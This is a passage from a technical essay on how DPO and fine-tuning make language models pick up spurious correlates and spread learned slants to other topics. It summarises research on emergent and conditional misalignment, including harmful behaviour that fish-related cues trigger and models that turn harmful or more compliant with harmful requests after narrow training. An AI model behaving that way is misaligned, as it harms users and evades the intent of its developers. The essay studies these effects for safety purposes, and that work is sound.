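Leakage enters with a minus sign because the approximate loss is a least-squares fit with the same target margin for every winner. Accuracy alone gives too large a margin to winners that are 3 points better and too small a margin to those that are 1 point better. A spurious feature gains weight if it helps even out these margins. Length does this here because it adds as much to narrow wins as to clear ones. If winners were longer than losers in clear wins and shorter in narrow ones, with no difference on average, length would get a negative weight and the model would learn to prefer short answers.

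The two terms can also cancel. Suppose the winner is longer in 65% of the pairs with a 1-point gap and in 95% of those with a 3-point gap. Its average advantage in length is 0.3 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, proportional to the accuracy gap. The numerator becomes 5 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 2 = 0, so length gets no weight even though the winner is longer in 80% of pairs.

### What the theorem assumes

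The theorem states that a spurious feature's weight is "generically" non-zero where training settles if the feature differs on average between winners and losers or correlates with a causal feature. The theorem relies on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | What it does |
|---|---|
| Changing only spurious features never changes which answer people prefer | Defines which features are spurious; the formula for the weights doesn't use it |
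| The score is a weighted sum of fixed features | Makes an exact formula possible and rules out learning new features |
| Margins stay small | Replaces the DPO loss with the least-squares approximation |
| No feature is an exact combination of the others | Gives the equations a single solution |
| The case is "generic" | Excludes cases where the two terms cancel |

The last of these excludes more cases than it seems to, because the way people label pairs can force an exact cancellation. Moya and colleagues treat the means and correlations as free to take any values, which gives such a cancellation probability zero. But if the feature differences between answers follow a joint normal distribution and the labels depend only on the causal features, the average spurious difference is always proportional to the average causal differences, and the two terms cancel exactly, however strong the correlation.

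The small-margin assumption also fails for the clearest pairs. The weights of 0.33 and 0.30 give them a margin of about 2.4, and the approximation is accurate only below 1. No finite weights minimise the exact loss on these pairs, because every winner is more accurate and raising the weight on accuracy always lowers the loss further. With enough training, the weight on length becomes negligible by comparison. Changing β does not prevent this, because it only rescales the weights. If annotators instead make occasional mistakes, choosing an answer with probability σ(causal score difference), DPO becomes a correctly specified logistic regression. With unlimited data, it recovers the true weights, including zero for every spurious feature.

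Correct labels and unlimited data can therefore be enough to remove the spurious weight from a linear scorer, if it is trained to completion and its inputs measure the causal features perfectly. Real training usually fails to meet at least one of these conditions. Developers stop early or penalise large changes, and quality is harder to measure from a text than length is. In the example with accuracy and length, adding a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the exact loss, with β = 1, gives weights of about 1.16 for accuracy and 0.56 for length. The spurious weight is about half the causal one, and more data from the same source would not change that.

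### A least-squares example

Ordinary least squares shows the effect of a penalty more simply than DPO does. Suppose the label equals a causal feature c, a spurious feature s has a correlation of 0.9 with c, and both features have unit variance. Without a penalty, the best fit gives c a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0, because c alone predicts every label correctly.

Now add a ridge penalty, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights and pulls both towards zero. The weights must satisfy

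1.1 w_c + 0.9 w_s = 1
0.9 w_c + 1.1 w_s = 0.9.

The solution is w_c = 0.29/0.40 = 0.725 and w_s = 0.09/0.40 = 0.225. The penalty favours splitting the weight between the two features, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. With c alone, the best weight is 0.909 and the error plus penalty is 0.091. Splitting the weight lowers that total to 0.0725.

The figures come from the variances and the correlation, so a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the spurious weight, 0.225. That weight would shrink if the penalty were smaller relative to the average error, or if training continued on data without the correlation. If the correlation reverses to −0.9 while the weights stay fixed, the average squared error rises from 0.015 to 0.238.

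A spurious feature can also gain weight without any penalty if the causal feature is noisy. Suppose the label is the true quality of an answer, with unit variance. The model's inputs are a causal feature equal to quality plus noise of variance 1, and a spurious feature equal to quality plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The best prediction gives them weights of 0.17 and 0.67. The spurious feature gets more weight because it predicts quality more accurately in the training data, and more data would not change that.

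### Tests on simulated data and hotels

Relying on a spurious feature does little harm when its correlation with quality stays the same after training. Moya and colleagues therefore divide a model's error on new data into the part caused by having too few training pairs, which shrinks as more are added, and the part caused by the change in the correlation, which remains.

Their linear simulations don't cleanly test whether this happens when labels depend only on the causal features. In the main set-up, the spurious features also influence the labels, which violates the theorem's first assumption. In one variant with labels set by the causal features alone, the spurious weights rose, then drifted down, but were still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. This is consistent with a slow approach to zero. In another, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed just below chance even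 with 50,000 training pairs. A correct logistic regression on normally distributed features would not score below chance, so the spurious features there probably carried information about the labels that the causal features lacked.

The neural-network test gave a clearer result. Each simulated item had a hidden quality that determined the labels. A fixed random network mixed the causal and spurious features, and a second network learned to score items from the mixture. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, the trained network chose the better item in about 25% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

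The published settings may explain this result. The ten causal features were quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, while one spurious feature followed quality with a strength of 6 and noise of only 0.15. That made the spurious feature a much less noisy measure of quality than the causal ones, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it. The test confirms that more data from the same source doesn't help in that situation, but it doesn't show that correlates persist when the causal features are as easy to read as the spurious ones.

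Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, with DPO and LoRA to recommend one of two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also included features that did not affect the label, such as street number, lobby size and number of employees. In training, the researchers correlated these features with each hotel's true value, so better hotels had larger lobbies and more staff. The model chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs with the correlation kept, 74% with it removed and 64% with it reversed.

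The model had learned something about the causal features, because it still beat chance when all the spurious ones pointed to the worse hotel. But it had to weigh several causal features to find the better hotel, while in training the size of the lobby alone would have predicted the answer almost as well. Some of the model's reliance on the spurious features may have come from pretraining, since travel writers often treat a newer building or a premium chain as a sign of quality. These features are spurious only because the researchers defined a hotel's value without them.

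### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training set, which are pairs of answers of equal quality that differ in their spurious features. The developers either label one answer the winner at random or include the pair twice with opposite labels, and they leave the DPO loss unchanged. The earlier *TODO* (2024) also trained on ties, but replaced the usual two-way ranking with a three-way one.

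Opposite labels cancel out only when the model scores the two answers equally. If it scores the longer answer higher by a margin of 1, a label in favour of that answer pushes the weight on length up with a strength of 0.27. The opposite label pushes it down with a strength of 0.73, because the loss gradient is larger when the label contradicts the model's ranking. The weight falls until the margin is zero, where the two pushes balance. Both answers are equally accurate, so the opposite labels don't change the weight on accuracy.

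In the earlier example, where length had a weight of 0.33 and accuracy 0.30, suppose a quarter of the training pairs are ties that differ by one unit of length. Under the same approximation, the weight on length falls to 0.19 and the weight on accuracy rises to 0.34. A short answer that is better by one point used to score slightly below a longer one and now scores above it.

Moya and colleagues also give a general limit on the weight that remains. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, and let the spurious differences in ties have k times the variance of those in ordinary pairs. If the spurious features vary equally and independently, tie training reduces their weights to at most

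α / (α + (1 − α)k)

of their former size. With k = 5, this is 64% when ties make up a tenth of the data and 37.5% when they make up a quarter. The result requires a further assumption, that adding ties doesn't strengthen the remaining push towards the spurious features. With several spurious features, the theorem limits the worst-case harm from a change in the correlation but doesn't guarantee less harm from every possible change.

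In the neural-network test, once there were enough data, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under reversed correlation from about 25% to 70%. With few pairs, the ties made little visible difference. In the hotel test, the ties paired hotels of nearly equal value, one with the best spurious features and the other with the worst. Accuracy stayed at 92% when the correlation was kept, rose from 74% to 83% when it was removed, and rose from 64% to 87% when it was reversed. The ties added training data, but the same number of ties with little contrast in their spurious features reached only 77% under reversal, so the contrast must have helped.

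The model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which is odd because a model that still somewhat favoured large lobbies should do worst under reversal. One possible explanation is that the spurious features all varied together in the ties, as they did in the reversed data, so the model learned to ignore that pattern better than it learned to ignore each feature separately.

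Developers can use tie training without knowing which features are spurious, because any feature that differs within the ties loses weight, but they do need to recognise when two answers are equally good. A commenter on the post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* points out that developers can observe only what looks good to a judge. If a careful judge picks the ties, training on them can reduce the model's reliance on features that fool a hasty judge, but it can't correct errors that the careful judge also makes. For example, a judge who finds right-leaning financial advice slightly more sensible would not mark it as equal to the same advice without the slant.

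### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally. To get more from a limited number of ties, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, first train a model on ordinary pairs alone. They then make candidate ties by copying the winning answer and changing only its spurious features, and measure the difference between the model's scores for the two versions. They keep the ties with the largest differences in either direction and train a new model on these and the ordinary pairs.

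In the linear model, a tie with margin m has a push proportional in strength to tanh(m/2). If the spurious differences in the ties follow a suitable normal distribution, a larger margin also makes the push more likely to go in a useful direction. The expected benefit is then proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 should help, on average, about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. Ties with the same margin can differ in their effect, and some increase reliance on spurious features because the other weights also adjust.

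Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a version of the hotel task and a task of choosing between a safe and an unsafe answer. In the second task, the safe answer was always the right choice, and in training it usually contained more copies of an emoji that the researchers had inserted. The accuracies below are for the reversed correlation, with 500 ties.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
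|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On the emoji task, it took 500 selected ties to beat 750 random ones. The advantage narrowed as the selection approached the whole pool, so the method mainly reduces the number of ties needed. The model still chose the unsafe answer in almost a third of pairs on the emoji task.

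In both tasks the researchers knew which features were spurious and could change them without affecting quality. Such changes are easy with an emoji but harder with a political slant, because rewriting an argument from another position may also make it better or worse. Selecting ties by margin could then favour faulty ones, since a large margin may mean that the two answers differ in quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural preference data and how many to use.

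### Which correlate a model learns

Training data usually contain several correlates, and their weights are not proportional to their correlations. Suppose the least-squares example has a second spurious feature with a correlation of 0.6, related to the first only through the causal feature. With the same penalty, the causal feature gets a weight of 0.70, the first spurious feature, with its correlation of 0.9, gets 0.22, and the second gets 0.06. The second spurious feature's correlation is two-thirds of the first's, but its weight is only about a quarter as large, because the other two features already provide most of what it could add.

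How much a model relies on a feature also depends on how strong that feature is in the input. In the example with one spurious feature, suppose the causal feature is scaled down to a third of its former size. It then needs three times the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, which makes the penalty on that weight nine times as large. The causal feature's effect on the prediction falls from 0.725 to 0.23, and the spurious feature's rises from 0.225 to 0.63. The spurious feature now has the larger effect, although the causal feature still determines every label and the correlation hasn't changed.

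Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained classifiers on datasets with two features, varying how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. Linear models showed little bias toward either feature, but adding a single hidden layer made networks over-rely on the one that was easier to extract, even when it predicted the label less well. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that networks learned the causal features more slowly when the spurious features were simpler or more strongly correlated with the label.

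These experiments trained classifiers on artificial or image data, so they are only a rough guide to fine-tuning a language model. A language model already represents features such as tone, length and political slant before fine-tuning begins. If the same principle holds, it should pick up correlates that pretraining has made easy to detect more readily than equally predictive ones it would have to learn from scratch. A conservative tone in the finance documents would then be more likely to affect the model than a slight excess of answers with an even number of words.

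The training method can also affect the outcome. Shuieh and colleagues, whose example of irrelevant dates appeared earlier, compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference methods, DPO and KTO, when 10% and 90% of the training examples were contaminated. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The tasks covered mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions from documents. The preference methods performed relatively well on mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with long and complex context. No method was best in every case, so switching from supervised to preference training doesn't reliably prevent a model from learning a correlate.

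## How an update on one topic reaches another

The linear model of preference training applied the same weights to every prompt. A real language model also has weights that matter a lot for some topics and hardly at all for others. How much a slant learned on one topic affects another depends on how much the two topics rely on the same weights.

### The inner product of two gradients

Let L_A be the log-probability that a model gives a particular answer to a question on topic A, and let L_B be the same for an answer on topic B. One step of supervised fine-tuning on the answer to A changes the weights by η∇L_A, where η is the step size and ∇L_A is the gradient, the direction that raises L_A fastest. To find the effect on B, multiply the change in each weight by how strongly L_B depends on that weight, and add up the results. For a small step this gives

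ΔL_B ≈ η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive if the weight changes that make A's answer more likely mostly make B's more likely too, negative if they mostly make B's less likely, and zero if the two answers depend on different weights. A's log-probability rises by η∇L_A · ∇L_A, so B's changes by (∇L_A · ∇L_B) / (∇L_A · ∇L_A) times as much.

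Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.001. Training on one topic therefore noticeably affects another only if their gradients have something in common, and storing both topics in the same network doesn't guarantee that.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the rule for whole answers and split the effect of training on one example on the model's output for another into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training answer, so training on an answer the model already gives with confidence has little influence on anything else. The second is the matrix of gradient inner products between the two examples, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. The third converts changes in the model's raw output scores into changes in log-probability.

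In DPO, the influence on B is the influence of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The effects of features the two answers share tend to cancel, but their differences can affect behaviour on B.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the rule with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for similar-looking images of other digits. Over a whole training run, 4s and 9s raise each other's probabilities, as do 3s and 5s. They suggest that the same effect causes some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. The paper considers only the first token of the answer, which largely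 determines whether the model refuses.

### One shared weight and one weight per topic

Suppose a model gives a right-leaning answer to 12% of questions on topic A and 12% on topic B. It is convenient to measure this in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are −2 for a probability of 12%, 0 for 50% and 2 for 88%. Fine-tuning can change three weights. The shared weight w adds to the log-odds on both topics, a adds only to A's and b only to B's:

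log-odds on A = −2 + w + a
log-odds on B = −2 + w + b.

The parameters w, a and b all start at zero. With respect to (w, a, b), the gradient of A's log-odds is (1, 1, 0) and that of B's is (1, 0, 1). Their inner product is 1, and the inner product of A's gradient with itself is 2, so B's log-odds change half as much as A's. If 88% of the training answers on A lean right, training stops when w and a have both reached 2. A's log-odds have then risen by 4 and B's by 2, which raises the probability of a right-leaning answer on B from 12% to 50%, although none of the training examples are about B.

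When training covers more topics, an untrained topic gains a larger share of what each trained topic gains. One step on each of n topics moves the shared weight n times and each trained topic's own weight once. Each trained topic therefore gains n + 1 and an untrained topic gains n, so with nine trained topics the untrained one gains 90% as much. A financial advice dataset covers many subtopics, such as pensions, mortgages and tax, and a slant common to all of them would push the same weights every time.

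Gilligan-Lee and colleagues build their method on this idea. They treat the total update as a sum of one gradient per example and assume that each gradient has a spurious part, which always points the same way, and a task part, which varies. If the spurious part has length 1 and the variation in the task part has length 5, over 100 examples the spurious parts add up to 100 and the random variation to about 50. However, any part of the task gradient that is common to all examples accumulates just as fast as the spurious part.

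### What training on one topic leaves undecided

The training examples on A require only that w + a equal 4. The model fits them equally well with w = 4 and a = 0, which makes it lean right on every topic that uses the shared weight, or with w = 0 and a = 4, which makes it lean right only on A. How far the behaviour spreads therefore depends on which solution the optimiser reaches first.

Adding questions from B with ordinary answers, of which 12% lean right as before, has no effect on average at the first step, because the model already answers B that way. But as training on A raises w, the model starts to lean right on B too often, and the examples from B lower both w and b. Lowering w also lowers A's log-odds, and the examples from A compensate, partly by raising a. Training settles at w = 4/3, a = 8/3 and b = −4/3, where the behaviour is confined to A, judging by these two topics alone.

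The table compares this result with the alternatives. C is a third topic that uses the shared weight but has no training examples. The last column is the sum of the squared weight changes.

| Solution | w | a | b | A | B | C | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 16 |
| Gradient descent on A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 8 |
| Gradient descent on A and B | 1.33 | 2.67 | −1.33 | 88% | 12% | 34% | 10.7 |
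| A's own weight only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 12% | 16 |

The ordinary examples from B have also partly taught the model about C. With ten such topics instead of one, w would fall to 1/3 and the figure for C to 16%. Examples from a topic that doesn't use the shared weight would change neither.

### General and narrow solutions

Gradient descent from zero finds the solution nearest to zero, and that solution is often a general one. Suppose the shared feature is three times as strong in the input, so that A's log-odds rise by 3w + a. Gradient descent on A now reaches w = 1.2 and a = 0.4, and B receives 90% of A's change. The squared distance from zero is 1.6, compared with 16 for using A's own weight alone. The general solution is nearer because a strong feature needs only a small weight, as in the least-squares example.

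The choice of optimiser also affects how much B changes. Adam, which most developers use, moves each weight by roughly the same amount however large its gradient is. In this example it would set both w and a to 1, so B would receive 75% of A's change instead of 90%.

A narrow solution can also be unstable. In the model with equal strengths, suppose training continues on A alone after the examples from B have confined the behaviour to A. If nothing else acts on the weights, they stay where they are. But even a slight pull towards the starting weights moves them back to w = a = 2 and b = 0, the smallest change from the start that still answers A as required, and B returns to 50%.

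Work on real models suggests a similar preference for general solutions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour limited to the training task. The small model shows how this could happen, but its result depends on the strength of the shared feature. If that feature were a third as strong as A's own feature, B would receive only 10% of A's change.

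### Confining a behaviour in real models

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 questions where keeping or sharing data is good advice, such as what to do with research data. They tested the models on privacy questions where the same advice is bad, such as what to do with an app's data on its users. Another model judged between 0.2% and 2.4% of the answers to the privacy questions to be misaligned before fine-tuning, and between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards.

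Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rates back to about where they had started. Even 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. In terms of the small model, the general examples probably made little use of the weights that research data and user data share.

The overlap seems to lie largely in how the model represents the questions. Consider one weight matrix W, which turns an input vector h into Wh. The gradient for this matrix is the product of h and a second vector g, which is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

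(h_A · h_B) × (g_A · g_B).

The first factor measures how similarly the model represents the two inputs at that layer. The second measures whether the same change in the layer's output would favour both answers. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 for the inputs and 0.5 for the output gradients, the cosine similarity of the gradients for the whole matrix is their product, 0.45.

Bakman and colleagues found that the original models represented the research questions and the privacy questions very similarly, and that training shifted both in similar directions. They then tried to separate the two sets of questions by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the representations of the training questions during fine-tuning. This reduced the spillover in most settings, but the models also learned the training answers less well, with an average loss of 1.32 compared with 0.94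 for ordinary fine-tuning. Weaker learning may therefore account for some of the reduction.

Even with examples from a second topic, training data can leave open which prompts will trigger a learned behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a training set in which 10% to 30% of the examples were harmful fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models showed little open misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it reappeared when a prompt contained cues related to fish or the sea. The models could learn from this set to link harmful behaviour to fish, but not to limit it to recipes, because the set contained no harmless examples about fish or the sea.

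### Starting gradients and later ones

The inner-product rule is exact only for infinitely small steps. A training run takes many steps, and the gradients can change between them. So even if the rule is nearly exact at each step, the gradients measured at the start may predict the final result poorly.

Suppose A and B share two weights in series, p and q, whose product pq is added to the log-odds on both topics. A also has its own weight, as before. If p and q both start at 0.1, the rule gives B only about 2% of A's change. But every step on A increases p and q, which makes both topics more sensitive to them. By the time many small steps have raised A's log-odds by 4, B's have risen by about 1.5, or 37% of A's change. Neural networks contain many such products because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. LoRA's corrections to the weight matrices are also products.

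Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, work out how far fine-tuning can depart from a linear version of the model, whose gradients never change. For a squared-error loss, they show that the weights move at most a distance proportional to the training time t. If training also pulls the weights back towards their starting point with strength λ, the limit is instead proportional to (1 − exp(−λt))/λ. For t = 20 and λ = 0.5, this reduces the factor from 20 to about 2. The model's outputs then stay closer to those of the linear version, although the limit on this gap still grows with time. Too strong a pull makes the model worse at the task.

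These limits concern the model's outputs on the training examples, so they don't guarantee anything about other topics. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors of between about 0.0007 and 0.018 for four real models with 7 to 34 billion weights, measured on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive and tracking a coin as people flip it. Small errors on these tasks make the linear account more plausible, but they don't show that it predicts a shift on gun control after training on pensions.

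Ren and Sutherland make a weaker assumption than linearity, namely that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. They report checks of this on both digits and language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also finds that the gradient similarity between examples is relatively stable during training. If so, gradients at the start of training could still be used to rank topics by how much they will shift, even when the predicted amounts are wrong.

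### How well gradient similarity predicts spillover

The most direct tests come from knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model's weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, give the example of changing Leonardo DiCaprio's nationality to Syrian. A consistent model should then also say that he speaks Arabic. Across many such edits, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original fact and a related one correlated with how well the related fact was updated, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the points formed two clusters, which probably correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that the edit should have left alone, which are the cases closest to unwanted spillover.

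*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) studies how editing one fact in a model can change its answers in unrelated domains, such as when an edit to a political fact changes an answer about music. It compares two predictors of the size of this effect on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, using five editing methods. Gradient similarity had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the effect, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the pairs. The cosine similarity between the model's activations for the two facts at one middle layer was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.92.

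That doesn't refute the inner-product rule. The editing methods change only certain layers, whereas the gradient comparison covered the whole model, including weights the edits left unchanged. Baser and colleagues also measured only the size of each effect. Activation similarity corresponds to the first factor in the matrix formula and can indicate that an answer will change, but not in which direction.

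Activations also help predict the effects of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, and scored the harmfulness of their answers to 822 other prompts. They also measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the training prompts. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73. The same test on the models before fine-tuning gave −0.07. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the best layer, so the correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker. For three of the datasets, nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more ways to answer badly.

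Nearness in this sense depends only partly on topic. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, training on the result produced on average 52.5% less misbehaviour on a standard set of questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise finds that misbehaviour spreads more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts in the same subject area. A slant learned from advice on pensions might therefore spread more easily to advice on diet than to a summary of pension law.

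The inner product is the same in both directions, which suggests that spillover should also be symmetric. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states this symmetry as a theorem for a single training step. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested it over whole training runs in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the effect on the other 23. The effect of training trait B on trait A only weakly predicted the effect of training A on B after supervised fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.56 after reinforcement learning.

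This asymmetry can occur even with a symmetric inner product. In the small model, suppose B's own feature is three times as strong, so that its log-odds rise by w + 3b. A step of a given size on either topic still changes the other's log-odds by the same amount. But raising A's log-odds by 4 raises B's by 2, while raising B's by 4 raises A's by only 0.4, because B needs a much smaller step. Developers usually train towards a certain result on the target, so the spillover can differ even when the influence per step is equal.

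Hunter and colleagues compared several other ways to forecast which traits would move after supervised fine-tuning. Gradient similarity was not in this comparison.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with the actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average shift when training on other traits | 0.58 |
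| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, at best | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

The third forecast doesn't take into account which trait the training targeted, yet it did as well as a prompt that named the trait. Much of the movement therefore came from fine-tuning in general. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, this movement was towards the base model, as if the new training had undone some of the old. An inner product with the training data would include this general movement, so a high value does not necessarily indicate a specific link between two traits.

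Across all methods, the average shift in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the shift in the target trait. Some traits moved much more than others, and in unexpected directions. For example, training on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Each combination of trait, method and model had only one training run, so the individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern.

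## Correlations the model learned before fine-tuning

Training on cooperation can change a model's response to harmful requests because the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights. This overlap probably comes largely from associations that the model learned in pretraining, such as the one between views on the economy and views on crime.

Suppose that 30% of the authors in the pretraining text lean right on economics. Of these, 80% also lean right on crime, compared with 20% of the other authors. Without any information about an author, a model should assign a 38% probability to a right-leaning view on crime. Given a right-leaning passage on economics by that author, it should raise the probability to 80%. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics could work much like that passage, except that the effect would outlast a single conversation.

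### Answers as a sum over personas

A latent trait is a general property the model can represent, such as a political leaning, that many separate answers express. A persona is a bundle of latent traits that the model treats as one character or author. To predict text by many different people, it helps to work out what kind of person is writing. One can therefore write the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over personas:

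P(y | x) = Σ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona).

The first factor is the weight on a persona, and the second is the probability that this persona would give the answer. In this simple form, the weight is the same for every prompt, so if fine-tuning on one topic changes it, answers on all topics can change. The persona weight corresponds to the shared weight in the previous section's small model.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into an account of AI assistants. They distinguish the language model from the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes when it answers a user. They propose that pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. In their account, later training uses each prompt and answer as evidence, giving more weight to hypotheses that predict the answer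 and less to those that predict the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so the wording of a prompt can affect which version of the Assistant appears.

Marks and colleagues recommend predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. In one of their cases, researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as a nineteenth-century writer might, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states. The bird names had nothing to do with the number of states, but someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be writing in that period.

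They also cite a feature in GPT-4o, a recurring pattern in the model's internal activity, that becomes more active after fine-tuning on harmful data. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it makes the model's answers more harmful, and weakening it makes them less harmful. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find them more often than their importance warrants.

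### A persona that starts at 1%

Suppose a model gives a weight of 1% to the persona of a conservative commentator and 99% to an ordinary assistant. Developers fine-tune it on 100 answers about pensions, and the commentator is 1.05 times as likely as the assistant to give each one. Bayes' rule multiplies the commentator's odds by 1.05 for every answer. The odds start at 1 to 99, and 1.05 to the hundredth power is about 131.5, so they end at about 131.5 to 99, which raises the commentator's weight to 57%.

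The first answer raises the weight only from 1% to 1.05%, and a person checking the data might see no slant in any of the answers. The table shows the effect on another topic, crime, on the assumption that the commentator leans right in 90% of answers and the assistant in 10%.

| Training answers about pensions | Weight on the commentator | Right-leaning answers about crime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
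| 50 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 57% | 56% |
| 150 | 94% | 85% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% |

The calculation treats every answer as independent evidence. If the 100 answers were really ten answers, each reworded ten times, they would count as about ten, and the commentator's weight would reach only 1.6%. In the original calculation, another 100 answers, each 1.05 times as likely to come from the assistant as from the commentator, would bring the commentator's weight back to 1%.

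### Why gradient training need not follow Bayes' rule

Suppose for now that training can change only the commentator's log-odds. For each answer, Bayes' rule adds ln 1.05, or 0.049, to the log-odds, whatever the commentator's current weight. A gradient step instead adds the step size times the change in weight that a Bayesian update on that answer would produce. That change is 0.0005 when the weight is 1% and 0.012 when it is 50%. A step size of 100 would match Bayes' rule at the starting weight of 1% but be 25 times too large at 50%. With a step size of 1, the weight after 100 answers would be 1.05%, compared with 57% under Bayes' rule.

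Developers also often train on the same data more than once. A second pass through the 100 answers adds no new evidence, but it changes the model's weights again. If each pass counted as new evidence, two passes would take the commentator to 99%.

A bigger difference is that real training can change far more than a persona's weight. As in the small model, it could fit the pension answers without affecting answers about crime, either by making the ordinary assistant lean right only on pensions or by raising the commentator's weight only for questions about money.

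Training may also change how the personas behave, and so damage them, whereas a Bayesian update changes only how much weight each one has. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when they filled in questionnaires in an assigned role, and that their answers varied more when researchers repeated a question in the same role.

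Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions the pretrained model on new evidence. In one of their tests, a user's message offered a harmless probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The text stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model behind it typically gave the two about equal chances across variants of the test. The result was part of the user's message, so if fine-tuning had changed only the Assistant, heads and tails should have stayed about equally likely. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may also affect other text that the model writes.

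### Two behaviours of a fictitious character

Pretraining data is so large and varied that it is hard to tell where an existing model learned to link two behaviours. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore created such links themselves in *Behavioral Couplings*. A behavioural coupling is a link in which training one behaviour brings out another that nobody trained.

The researchers invented three characters with two behaviours each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a friendly rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents in six formats, including encyclopaedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these documents with educational web text of about the same total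 word count and trained models to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that targeted only the first behaviour. For Acaciawl, the questions asked about a favourite animal and the answers named the owl. They then tested for the second behaviour with ten questions, such as what the model's favourite tree was, and sampled ten answers to each. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

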